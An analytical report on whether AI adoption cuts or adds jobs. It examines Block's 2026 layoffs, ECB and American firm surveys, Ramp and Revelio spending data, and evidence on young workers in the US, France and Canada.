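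Block's reliability figures show no sign of damage from the layoffs. In May it reported that the rate of incidents after a code change had fallen by more than 40% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and had kept improving since the layoffs. It credited both AI and a wider effort to make its systems reliable. The figure covers software faults, so it would not reflect slower customer support or more mistakes in fraud checks.

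Block began cutting jobs again on 4 November, the day after it published its third-quarter results, but has not disclosed how many. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relies on messages seen by Business Insider, names customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content among the teams affected. In February, Dorsey had argued for one deep cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust. Block's shares rose 15.3% on 4 November to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), about 60% above their price before the February announcement. The better results and forecasts are a more likely reason for the rise than the new layoffs.

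In the November message, Block told staff that it was "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI, which is slight evidence against the idea that it always uses AI as an excuse. Routine support and risk checks are also tasks that AI could plausibly take over. But a company that has to cut again eight months after losing two-fifths of its staff may have misjudged how many people it needed the first time.

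Dorsey's explanation has also shifted in emphasis. According to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish report of 5 December, he said he had laid off the 4,000 because the chain of command was slowing down information, and he described a company with fewer bosses. AI could have a part in this, because Block's staff work remotely and record most decisions in writing, so software could collect and pass on what managers used to relay. But companies were removing layers of management long before AI agents existed, and a company with too many managers can gain from doing so without new technology.

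### How to tell AI from overstaffing

Block could have succeeded with fewer people either because AI had taken over their work or because it had been overstaffed, so its success does not settle how much of the cut was due to AI. A company with 100 employees could dismiss 40 of them and keep the same sales at lower cost if AI had taken over 40% of the work, but also if those 40 people had little to do. The faster pace of work that Dorsey described in August could also come from having fewer meetings and approvals.

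Records from before the layoffs would be more informative, because they could show whether Block's need for staff fell as AI spread or whether it already had more staff than it needed. Dorsey complained about Block's size in 2023, before Goose existed, so the company clearly had some surplus then. It had shed about 2,800 employees by the end of 2025, and the question is how much of the surplus remained.

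It would also help if Block published how much each team used AI before February, how many people the team lost and how much work it has completed since. If teams that barely used AI lost just as many people and coped just as well, overstaffing would be the better explanation. If only teams that used AI heavily kept up with their work, Dorsey's account would look much stronger.

A company that replaces people with AI has to pay for the computing, so its software bill should rise as its wage bill falls. In the last quarter of 2025, Block reduced its development costs by spending less on software and cloud services. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent less on development staff and more on software and cloud services, which is consistent with Dorsey's explanation. But Block did not report how much of the extra spending was for AI, and the layoffs affected only about a month of that quarter.

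Block's future hiring may be the most practical test of how much AI contributed to the cut. Once a company has removed its surplus staff, it needs more people as its workload grows, unless each employee keeps getting more done. Block expects gross profit to grow by at least 15% in 2027. If it handles many more customers, support requests and new products with about the same number of employees, overstaffing in 2025 will become a less convincing explanation for the cut. Growth that comes mainly from larger loans would be much weaker evidence, since a large loan takes hardly any more work than a small one.

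## Do other surveys of firms agree, and what do firms expect next?

Like the ECB survey, American studies found that firms using AI had not, on average, cut staff because of it by late 2025. Their results differ on whether AI made firms grow. Finance chiefs in one survey said AI had hardly changed their headcount, while a study of company spending found that the heaviest buyers of AI grew by a tenth in two years. Few firms expected AI to eliminate many jobs within a year, but more expected losses over three to five years.

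### What American finance chiefs reported

The Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, two of the US central bank's regional banks, run a quarterly survey of finance chiefs with Duke University. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used the survey to ask how AI had changed companies. They received 603 answers between 11 November and 16 December 2025, almost the same weeks as the ECB's December round, and another 145 by mid-January from other finance executives, including Duke alumni.

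On average, the executives estimated that AI's effect on employee numbers was close to zero in 2025 and expected the same for 2026. Large companies, however, expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.8% in 2026. That would be about 80 jobs at a company with Block's former headcount, compared with the more than 4,000 that Block cut. Results differed by size in a similar way in the ECB post, where small firms accounted for the extra hiring and large firms showed no detectable effect.

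Baslandze and colleagues had no comparison group. They relied on executives to separate AI's effect on their own company from other causes of growth, and another of the executives' answers suggests that this is difficult. The executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but Baslandze and colleagues got a much smaller figure when they calculated the gain from AI's reported effects on revenue and employment. They think some benefits had not yet reached sales, or came as better quality that revenue does not capture. The executives may also have overestimated how much AI had helped.

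An average can also hide a few very large cuts. If one in 50 large companies of equal size cut its staff by 41%, as Block did, and the others cut nobody, the average fall would be

0.02 × 41% ≈ 0.8%.

The survey therefore can't rule out other companies like Block, but it is much harder to reconcile with Dorsey's forecast that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. If half of all companies did, the average cut across all of them would be about 20%. The finance chiefs were planning nothing close to that, although they answered before Dorsey's announcement.

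### Headcount at the heaviest spenders

Ramp, an American payments company like Block, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, studied how headcount changed after firms began paying for AI. *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that they linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio's staff records for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month with AI vendors for three months in a row.

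The researchers then divided adopters by how much they spent per employee in those first three months. Heavy spenders paid about $33 per employee a month and light spenders about $3, according to TechRadar's *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than firms that never adopted AI, so the researchers compared each group with firms in the same sector and spending band that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

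Over 24 months, headcount at heavy spenders rose by 10.2% relative to the comparison firms, or about 5% a year. Entry-level headcount rose by about 12%. The researchers detected no change at light spenders. The gap between heavy spenders and the comparison firms was negligible in the month of adoption and much larger after 12 to 18 months.

Lebastard and Sondermann found a similar pattern in Europe, with extra growth among heavy users of AI and no significant difference among users as a whole. But the two studies may share a weakness. Comparing early with late adopters removes many of the differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that never do, but firms still choose when to adopt. A start-up that has just raised money might buy AI tools in March and hire 20 people by September. The purchase would come before the hiring without causing it, because the new money paid for both. Raymond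 and Dillon found that early buyers of GitHub Copilot were already hiring faster before the product existed.

The definition of heavy spending may also have made very small firms more likely to count as heavy spenders. A firm spending the minimum of $100 a month counts as a heavy spender if it has three employees ($33 each) but as a light one if it has 33 ($3 each). The comparison firms were in the same spending band, so this need not bias the result. But if the finding depends on many tiny firms, it would be a poor guide to a company with 10,000 employees.

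The two-year figure also comes from firms that adopted AI fairly early. Kerravala was writing in early July 2026, so any firm with 24 months of records must have adopted AI by about mid-2024. Firms that adopted later, with better tools, could contribute only to the results for shorter periods.

The published figures for separate departments are also puzzling. Kerravala reports that engineering staff grew by more than 7%, and sales, customer service, finance and administration by similar or slightly smaller amounts. Total growth is the average of the growth in each department, weighted by size. For the total to reach 10.2%, other departments must have grown by more than that, unless the researchers calculated the total differently.

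Ramp sells company payment cards and software for managing spending, including AI tools for finance departments, so a finding that AI spending goes with growth is good publicity for it. The result may still be right, but Ramp's commercial interest is a good reason for outside economists to repeat the analysis. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms, and a firm that pays for AI outside Ramp's platform could be counted as not using it. Revelio builds its staff records largely from online professional profiles, which people may be slow to update after losing a job.

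The 10.2% is nevertheless compatible with the finance chiefs' answers. Suppose that 7% of American firms used AI heavily, as in the euro area, and that AI increased their headcount by 5% a year without affecting anyone else's. The average effect across all firms would be

0.07 × 5% ≈ 0.35%,

which is close to zero. The finance chiefs' average therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the growth that Ramp and Revelio found at heavy spenders.

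### What firms expected over the next year

Lebastard and Sondermann also looked at how euro area firms expected their workforce to change over the next year. Expectations did not differ markedly between firms already using or investing in AI and other firms. Firms that planned to invest in AI, whether a little or a lot, were more likely to expect their workforce to grow, even after the economists accounted for the firms' other investment plans. They concluded that spending on AI was unlikely to cause a pause in hiring over the next year.

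That conclusion reasonably describes firms' plans, but it is weaker evidence that investing in AI creates jobs, because a manager who expects a good year is more likely to plan both new software and new staff. Holding other investment plans fixed accounts for some of this optimism, but probably not all of it.

In results Ferrando and colleagues published in March, firms making significant use of AI expected their headcount to grow by 2.8% over the next 12 months, while non-users expected 0.6%. After the economists controlled for size, sector and country, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra employee for a firm of 77 people. In July, they put the gap at 1.1 points and called the estimate imprecise.

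Both estimates come from the December 2025 interviews, so the difference reflects the economists' methods, not a change in firms' plans. Their results on wages changed more. In March they reported that heavy users expected wages to rise 0.6 percentage points faster than non-users did, but in July they found no statistically significant difference. With only about 350 heavy users, fairly small choices in the calculation can affect estimates like these.

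These figures seem to conflict with Lebastard and Sondermann's finding that current users had much the same hiring plans as other firms. The results differ partly because most current users use AI only lightly, and partly because Lebastard and Sondermann controlled for more factors, including recent sales, profits and planned AI investment. Heavy users planned to invest the most in AI. If firms that planned to invest more also planned to hire more, the calculation could attribute the extra expected growth mostly to planned investment rather than current use.

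Even if AI caused the whole 1.3-point gap, it would increase employment at the surveyed firms by less than 0.1% over the year, because heavy users made up 7% of firms, weighted by employment.

Some technology firms expected to do more without a matching increase in staff. In information technology, communications and research, heavy users of AI were more likely than non-users to expect productivity to rise. Ferrando and colleagues measured this using sales and employment, so a firm could count as expecting a rise without planning any layoffs, as with their results for current productivity.

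### What firms expected over three to five years

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%.

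These forecasts fit together. Dividing the expected output by the expected output per worker gives a new headcount of

1.008 ÷ 1.014 ≈ 0.994,

or about 0.6% fewer people. That is close to the 0.7% the executives gave. They expected AI to increase output, but not by enough to keep everyone employed. The expected loss is still small, at less than a quarter of a percent a year. Block's cut was almost 60 times as large as the three-year forecast.

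Employees, whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed separately, by contrast expected AI to increase employment by 0.5% over three years. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's executive board, pointed out this disagreement between executives and employees in his 23 March speech, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). Executives decide how many people to employ, so their expectations are probably the better guide to their own firms' plans. But neither group had much experience of AI changing employment, since most firms had seen no effect so far.

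The finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected some kinds of job to shrink more than total employment. They expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by 0.76% in 2026 and 2.19% in 2028, and skilled technical staff to make up part of the difference. Large companies and those investing most in AI were more likely to expect a smaller share of routine workers, while small companies were more likely to expect more technical staff. For someone who loses a clerical job at a large company, the new jobs may therefore be at other firms and need different skills.

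The forecast that looks furthest ahead comes from a survey by Germany's Ifo Institute, which Reuters reported alongside the ECB finding. More than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to a copy of the Reuters report on the website of Aaj TV, a Pakistani broadcaster. This is a share of firms, so the number of jobs lost would depend on how deeply each one cut. If 26 of 100 equally large firms each cut 5% of their staff and the others changed nothing, total employment would fall by 1.3%, or by 5.2% if each of the 26 cut 20%. Hiring by any firms that expected AI to create jobs would offset part of the loss.

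The table puts the forecasts in order of how far ahead they look.

| Who gave the forecast | Period | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area firms making significant use of AI | 12 months | Headcount growth 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than at non-users |
| Euro area firms planning to invest in AI | 12 months | More likely than other firms to expect growth |
| Large American companies | 2026 | AI reduces employment by 0.8% |
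| Executives in four countries | 3 years | AI reduces employment by 0.7% |
| German firms | 5 years | More than a quarter expect AI to lead to job cuts |

### How firms can expect both growth and job cuts

These forecasts differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. In the ECB survey, firms forecast their total headcount, including growth unrelated to AI. The American finance chiefs and the executives in four countries estimated the effect of AI alone. A firm could expect its headcount to grow by 2.8% in a given year and also believe it would have grown by 3.5% without AI. For that year, it would count as a growing firm in the ECB survey and as one where AI reduces employment in the others.

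Timing can also explain the difference if firms hire some people to introduce AI. The hypothetical firm below does this, then needs fewer people once the new system works.

| | Existing work | Introducing and running AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adopting AI | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After one year | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| After three years | 90 | 2 | 92 |

A firm that uses AI could have grown after one year and still be right to expect AI to cut jobs within five years. If enough firms follow this path, the positive result in the ECB post could turn negative, even though it was correct for 2025.

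There is little evidence for this explanation, though. If firms hired mainly to introduce AI, those planning to spend the most on it should also have been the most likely to plan new jobs. Lebastard and Sondermann found more hiring plans at every level of planned AI investment, but did not report a stronger link at higher levels. The results from Ramp and Revelio only partly fit the explanation. Heavy spenders added staff in sales, customer service and finance as well as engineering, and the gap was still widening after a year. That looks more like general expansion than temporary hiring to introduce AI, whether or not AI caused the expansion.

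Some firms may also be cutting staff because of AI while others grow. If a quarter of firms cut staff and the rest grow, the average firm can still expect to add people.

### How well managers forecast their own staffing

Managers know their own budgets and vacancies, so they should be better than outsiders at predicting their headcount a few months ahead. Predicting how AI will change that headcount over several years is much harder, because the effect depends on tools that don't exist yet and on how customers and competitors respond. Most firms are also predicting that AI will affect them differently than it has so far.

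*The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) compared American managers' forecasts of sales growth with what happened. The managers were too confident in their forecasts, though not too optimistic on average. They also gave too much weight to recent results, so they expected too much growth after a good period and too little after a bad one. If managers make the same mistake about staffing, heavy users of AI probably overestimated their future hiring, because their sales and workforces had recently grown faster than those of other firms.

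Large layoffs are especially hard to capture in a survey, because a few people can decide on them suddenly. Block was still recruiting for its Goose team weeks before it cut two-fifths of its staff. If a finance manager there had answered a survey honestly in November 2025, their forecast for 2026 might still have missed the cut.

The ECB will soon be able to check some of these forecasts, because firms that answered in December 2025 were looking ahead to December 2026. It could compare each returning firm's expected change in headcount with the actual change, then see whether heavy users of AI had been more optimistic than other firms. It would also need to account for firms that had closed or stopped answering, since they may have done worse than the rest.

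### Do answers from late 2025 still apply?

AI use has spread quickly since the December 2025 interviews. The share of euro area workers using AI in their jobs rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail. Firms had planned to spend 9% of their investment on AI, and in December 2026 the ECB put the figure for the year at around 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*).

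The data on how heavily firms use AI are older. In a speech on 30 October 2026, Lane still relied on the December 2025 survey round for the share of firms using AI significantly, according to EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that 20.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The two surveys asked different questions, so their levels are not comparable, but the Eurostat figures show that use was already growing quickly before 2026.

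Wider use of AI could change the hiring result even if AI's effect on each firm stayed the same. The heavy users of 2025 were a small group that included many young firms and technology firms. If established manufacturers and retailers have since joined them, the average heavy user is probably growing more slowly. The gap in hiring could then shrink or disappear without AI having replaced anyone.

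The tools have also changed. The ECB's interviewers did not mention AI agents when they explained to firms what they meant by AI. In his March speech, Lane said agents might increasingly act independently instead of just helping people with their work. At Block, the sharp rise in code changes per engineer came between January and April 2026, after the ECB had finished its interviews. The December answers are therefore good evidence of how firms used AI in 2025, but weak evidence of how agents will affect staffing.

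ECB officials and economists have continued to describe the effects on jobs so far as mild. Lane said in March that the eventual effect would depend partly on how fast firms adopted AI and how easily workers could move between jobs. In a June text that EACCNY republished, ECB economists repeated the finding that heavy users were more likely to add staff, but wrote that AI's effect on employment was difficult to measure at such an early stage. In October, Lane said that European households were on the whole favourable about AI's effect on employment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*, and that the size and timing of any wider transformation were still highly uncertain. Households' optimism does not show what firms are doing, and the figures on firms' AI use in his speech came from the same interviews as the March post.

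Lane's October speech also included a simulation with a less comfortable result for technology workers. It assumed that every country's IT services industry became 30% more productive. By 2030, output in the euro area would be 3.8% higher and real wages 4.3% higher, but employment in the IT sector would be 4.4% lower. If output per worker in the sector rose by the full 30%, its total output would change by a factor of

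1.30 × 0.956 ≈ 1.24.

In the simulation, the sector could sell almost a quarter more and still need fewer people. Lane presented this as a consequence of the simulation's assumptions, not as a forecast. By contrast, the survey found that heavy AI users were adding staff in 2025, and IT and research firms were the most likely to be heavy users.

On 4 December 2026, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, gave a more modest estimate for the whole economy. He said fast, broad adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and slower adoption about half as much, Stanciuc reported. Even with fast adoption, the gain would total only 3% to 4% over ten years. If sales grew by the same additional amount, firms would need as many people as before. For most companies to cut as deeply as Block did, productivity would have to rise much more than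 the ECB expects, or output would have to fall severely.

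## Can firms that use AI add staff while some workers lose out?

Yes, a firm that uses AI can grow by hiring different people than before, or by winning business from rivals that then shrink. In the United States and France, employment of young people has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where it could do a large share of the tasks, but total employment has not clearly fallen. Economists disagree about how much of this weakening is due to AI.

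### How total employment can fall while the AI user grows

In the earlier example, two accountancy firms start with 50 employees each, and the one that adopts AI grows to 60 while the other shrinks to 35. Suppose each accountant can serve 10 clients, and AI raises this to 12.5. The adopter cuts its fees, takes 150 clients from its rival and attracts 100 people who used to do their own accounts.

| | Clients before | Staff before | Clients after | Staff after |
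|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with AI | 500 | 50 | 750 | 60 |
| Firm without AI | 500 | 50 | 350 | 35 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 95 |

The market has grown by 10%, but five jobs have gone. The adopter needs 10 fewer people to serve its original 500 clients. Each client who switches takes away a tenth of a job at the rival and adds only 0.08 of a job at the adopter, so the 150 switches cost another three jobs. The 100 new clients add eight:

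−10 − 3 + 8 = −5.

The result depends on how many new clients the lower fees attract. If they attracted about 163 instead of 100, the two firms would still employ 100 people between them.

Computer programming may be an industry where AI-using firms add staff while some workers lose out. Insee (2026), France's statistics office, reported in March that employment in the industry had been declining for two years in both France and the United States, although the value of its output was rising. Yet in the ECB survey, firms in information technology, communications and research were the most likely to use AI heavily, and heavy users were adding staff. Both findings can be true if heavy users in programming grew while other firms in the industry shrank by more. Economists would have to follow individual programming firms to check this. The ECB's sector is also much broader than programming.

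### How growth offset losses before generative AI

ECB economists have cited a finding by Hampole and colleagues that employment grew faster at American firms that use AI. Hampole and colleagues also studied particular occupations. Murray's *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* describes how they used text analysis to measure which tasks AI could do in each job between 2010 and 2023. When AI could do most of the tasks in a job, the share of a firm's staff in that job fell by about 14%. Employment could grow in jobs where AI could do only a few tasks, because people spent more time on the other tasks.

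Firms that greatly increased their use of AI also grew faster. Over five years, their employment growth was about 6% higher and their sales growth 9.5% higher. Combining the 6% with the 14% shows how a growing firm can need fewer people in an exposed job. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, including 100 analysts whose tasks AI can mostly do. If the firm grows by 6% and the analysts' share of its staff falls by 14%, it ends up with

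1,060 × 8.6% ≈ 91 analysts.

The firm has added 60 people and lost nine analysts. It would have had to grow by about 16% to keep all 100. (Hampole and colleagues estimated the two effects separately, so this is only an illustration.)

Across the economy, growth at AI-using firms largely made up for such losses. In the best-paid occupations, which include management analysts and aerospace engineers, exposure to AI reduced employment within firms by about 3.5% over five years. But these workers were often at growing firms that used AI, so their share of total employment still rose by about 3%. AI could do little of the work in food service, but employers there rarely used it and grew more slowly, so food service workers' share of total employment fell.

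By the end of 2023, AI had not caused major changes in total American employment. Hiring by AI-using firms could therefore plausibly offset the jobs AI takes over, but some of these firms' growth may have come at their rivals' expense. Most of the data also predate generative AI. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the study's economists, told Murray that the newer tools might take on a wider range of tasks, leaving fewer for people to move to.

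### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that some workers are losing out comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how much a language model could do or speed up their tasks. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in the other three.

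That does not mean employment fell by 19%. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, it fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

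Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had, so counts of announced layoffs would miss most of the change. The losses were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, judging by records of how they use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people use it more to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the written knowledge people learn in formal education, and less good at what they learn from experience.

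According to Fortune, economists at Google blamed the gap instead on interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms.

The gap also shrinks when the economists hold education fixed, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. These weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The education result is ambiguous in the same way as the ECB survey result that controls for sales. Holding education fixed removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, but the control is needed if demand for graduates fell for another reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

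The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than ten employees, whereas small firms accounted for the extra hiring reported in the ECB post. The American and European findings therefore come largely from firms of different sizes.

According to AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used CVs and job advertisements to track 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters sharply slowed their hiring of junior staff, while their senior employment continued to grow. An adopter could therefore truthfully report a larger workforce while offering fewer entry-level jobs.

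### Fewer permanent hires in France

In *Generative AI*, a French study that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues looked at both firms and young workers. They combined official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. They also used a language model to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact it required. Translators, journalists and word-processor operators were among the most exposed.

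Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives these changes for 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts between November 2022 and March 2026.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contract endings | −23% | −6% |

The hiring gap between the two kinds of occupation narrowed with workers' age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

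Because departures fell too, the number of young people employed changed much less than the number hired. An occupation that used to gain 100 young people a month and lose 100 would now gain 72 and lose 77. Its young workforce would shrink by only five a month, despite 28 fewer openings for newcomers. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people left, which left employers with fewer posts to refill. But people may also have stayed because they saw few openings elsewhere, so it is hard to say which came first.

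Le Monde Informatique puts the loss in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. If that is the whole of the 28% fall, young people used to get about 265,000 such jobs a year. If hiring had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed occupations, they would still have lost about 20,000 of those jobs a year. The other 55,000 or so would be due to AI or other factors that affected the exposed occupations more.

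Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This result does not support the idea that AI makes French firms grow, but it does not contradict the ECB post. A gap of four percentage points in the chance of growing over one quarter could easily be too small to show up in total employment. The firm comparison also does not show what happened to young people, so Bergeaud and colleagues needed the records of hires and departures to find out.

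### Which findings conflict

Some of the findings only seem to disagree. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, which Statistics Canada published in January 2026, reported that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. That matches the American totals and is compatible with fewer openings for beginners.

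*AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026), an ECB analysis, compared US occupations in which AI is likely to replace workers with those in which it is not. According to thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, AI widened the gap in employment growth between the two groups from 2019 to 2025, but no wage gap opened. The gap in employment growth can widen while both groups grow, so the result does not show that AI reduced total employment. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT or in the first two years after it, and the period includes the pandemic, which affected occupations very differently. The wage result fits the ADP records, in which firms had adjusted the number of young people they employed but not their base pay.

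Two studies disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent effect of AI on early-career workers. Many jobs that people can do from home can also be partly done by AI, so a study that considers only AI may attribute the effect of remote work to it. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. When they separated the two factors, remote work was still associated with less hiring of beginners, while the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, but the gap for young people remained. They measured the number of people employed, not hires, and their data run to June 2026. Those differences might explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

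The evidence on entry-level workers at AI-using firms also conflicts. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that adopters hired fewer juniors, while Ramp and Revelio Labs found that entry-level headcount grew by about 12% at the firms that spent the most on AI. The two teams defined adopters differently, and a firm that advertises for someone to integrate AI may be planning a bigger reorganisation than one that buys subscriptions.

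Researchers in Canada agree that young people are having trouble finding work but disagree on the cause. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). The Bank of Canada, however, found that since 2019 it had become increasingly hard for unemployed people to get work in highly exposed occupations, compared with less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed similar. Both findings could be right if this problem, which built up from 2019, began before generative AI.

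### What the ECB could not see in its survey

If the French pattern held across the euro area, the ECB survey would barely show it, because the answers cover only the net change in a firm's staff. A firm that replaced five departing employees with five experienced people, rather than five graduates as it used to, would report no change. So would a firm where two people left and two joined, even if ten usually leave and ten join.

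The survey also leaves out firms that have closed. If the accountancy firm without AI had lost clients and shut down, it could not have answered in December, and only the growing adopter would have appeared in the results. People looking for a first job do not appear either, because the ECB interviews employers.

Payroll records by age would supply part of the missing evidence. CEPS's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program* describes a plan to repeat the American study with European payroll data for 2021 to 2025 from the company Acerta. In Sweden, which is outside the euro area, economists have already found that young people are finding it harder to enter work, especially as software developers and customer service staff. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes this partly to generative AI.

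The ECB could also follow the French example and link its survey answers to official employment records to see whether heavy users of AI were hiring fewer beginners even as they grew. But most of the roughly 350 heavy users in its survey were small firms, many of which may hire no young people in a given quarter, so it would need a much larger sample to measure the difference.
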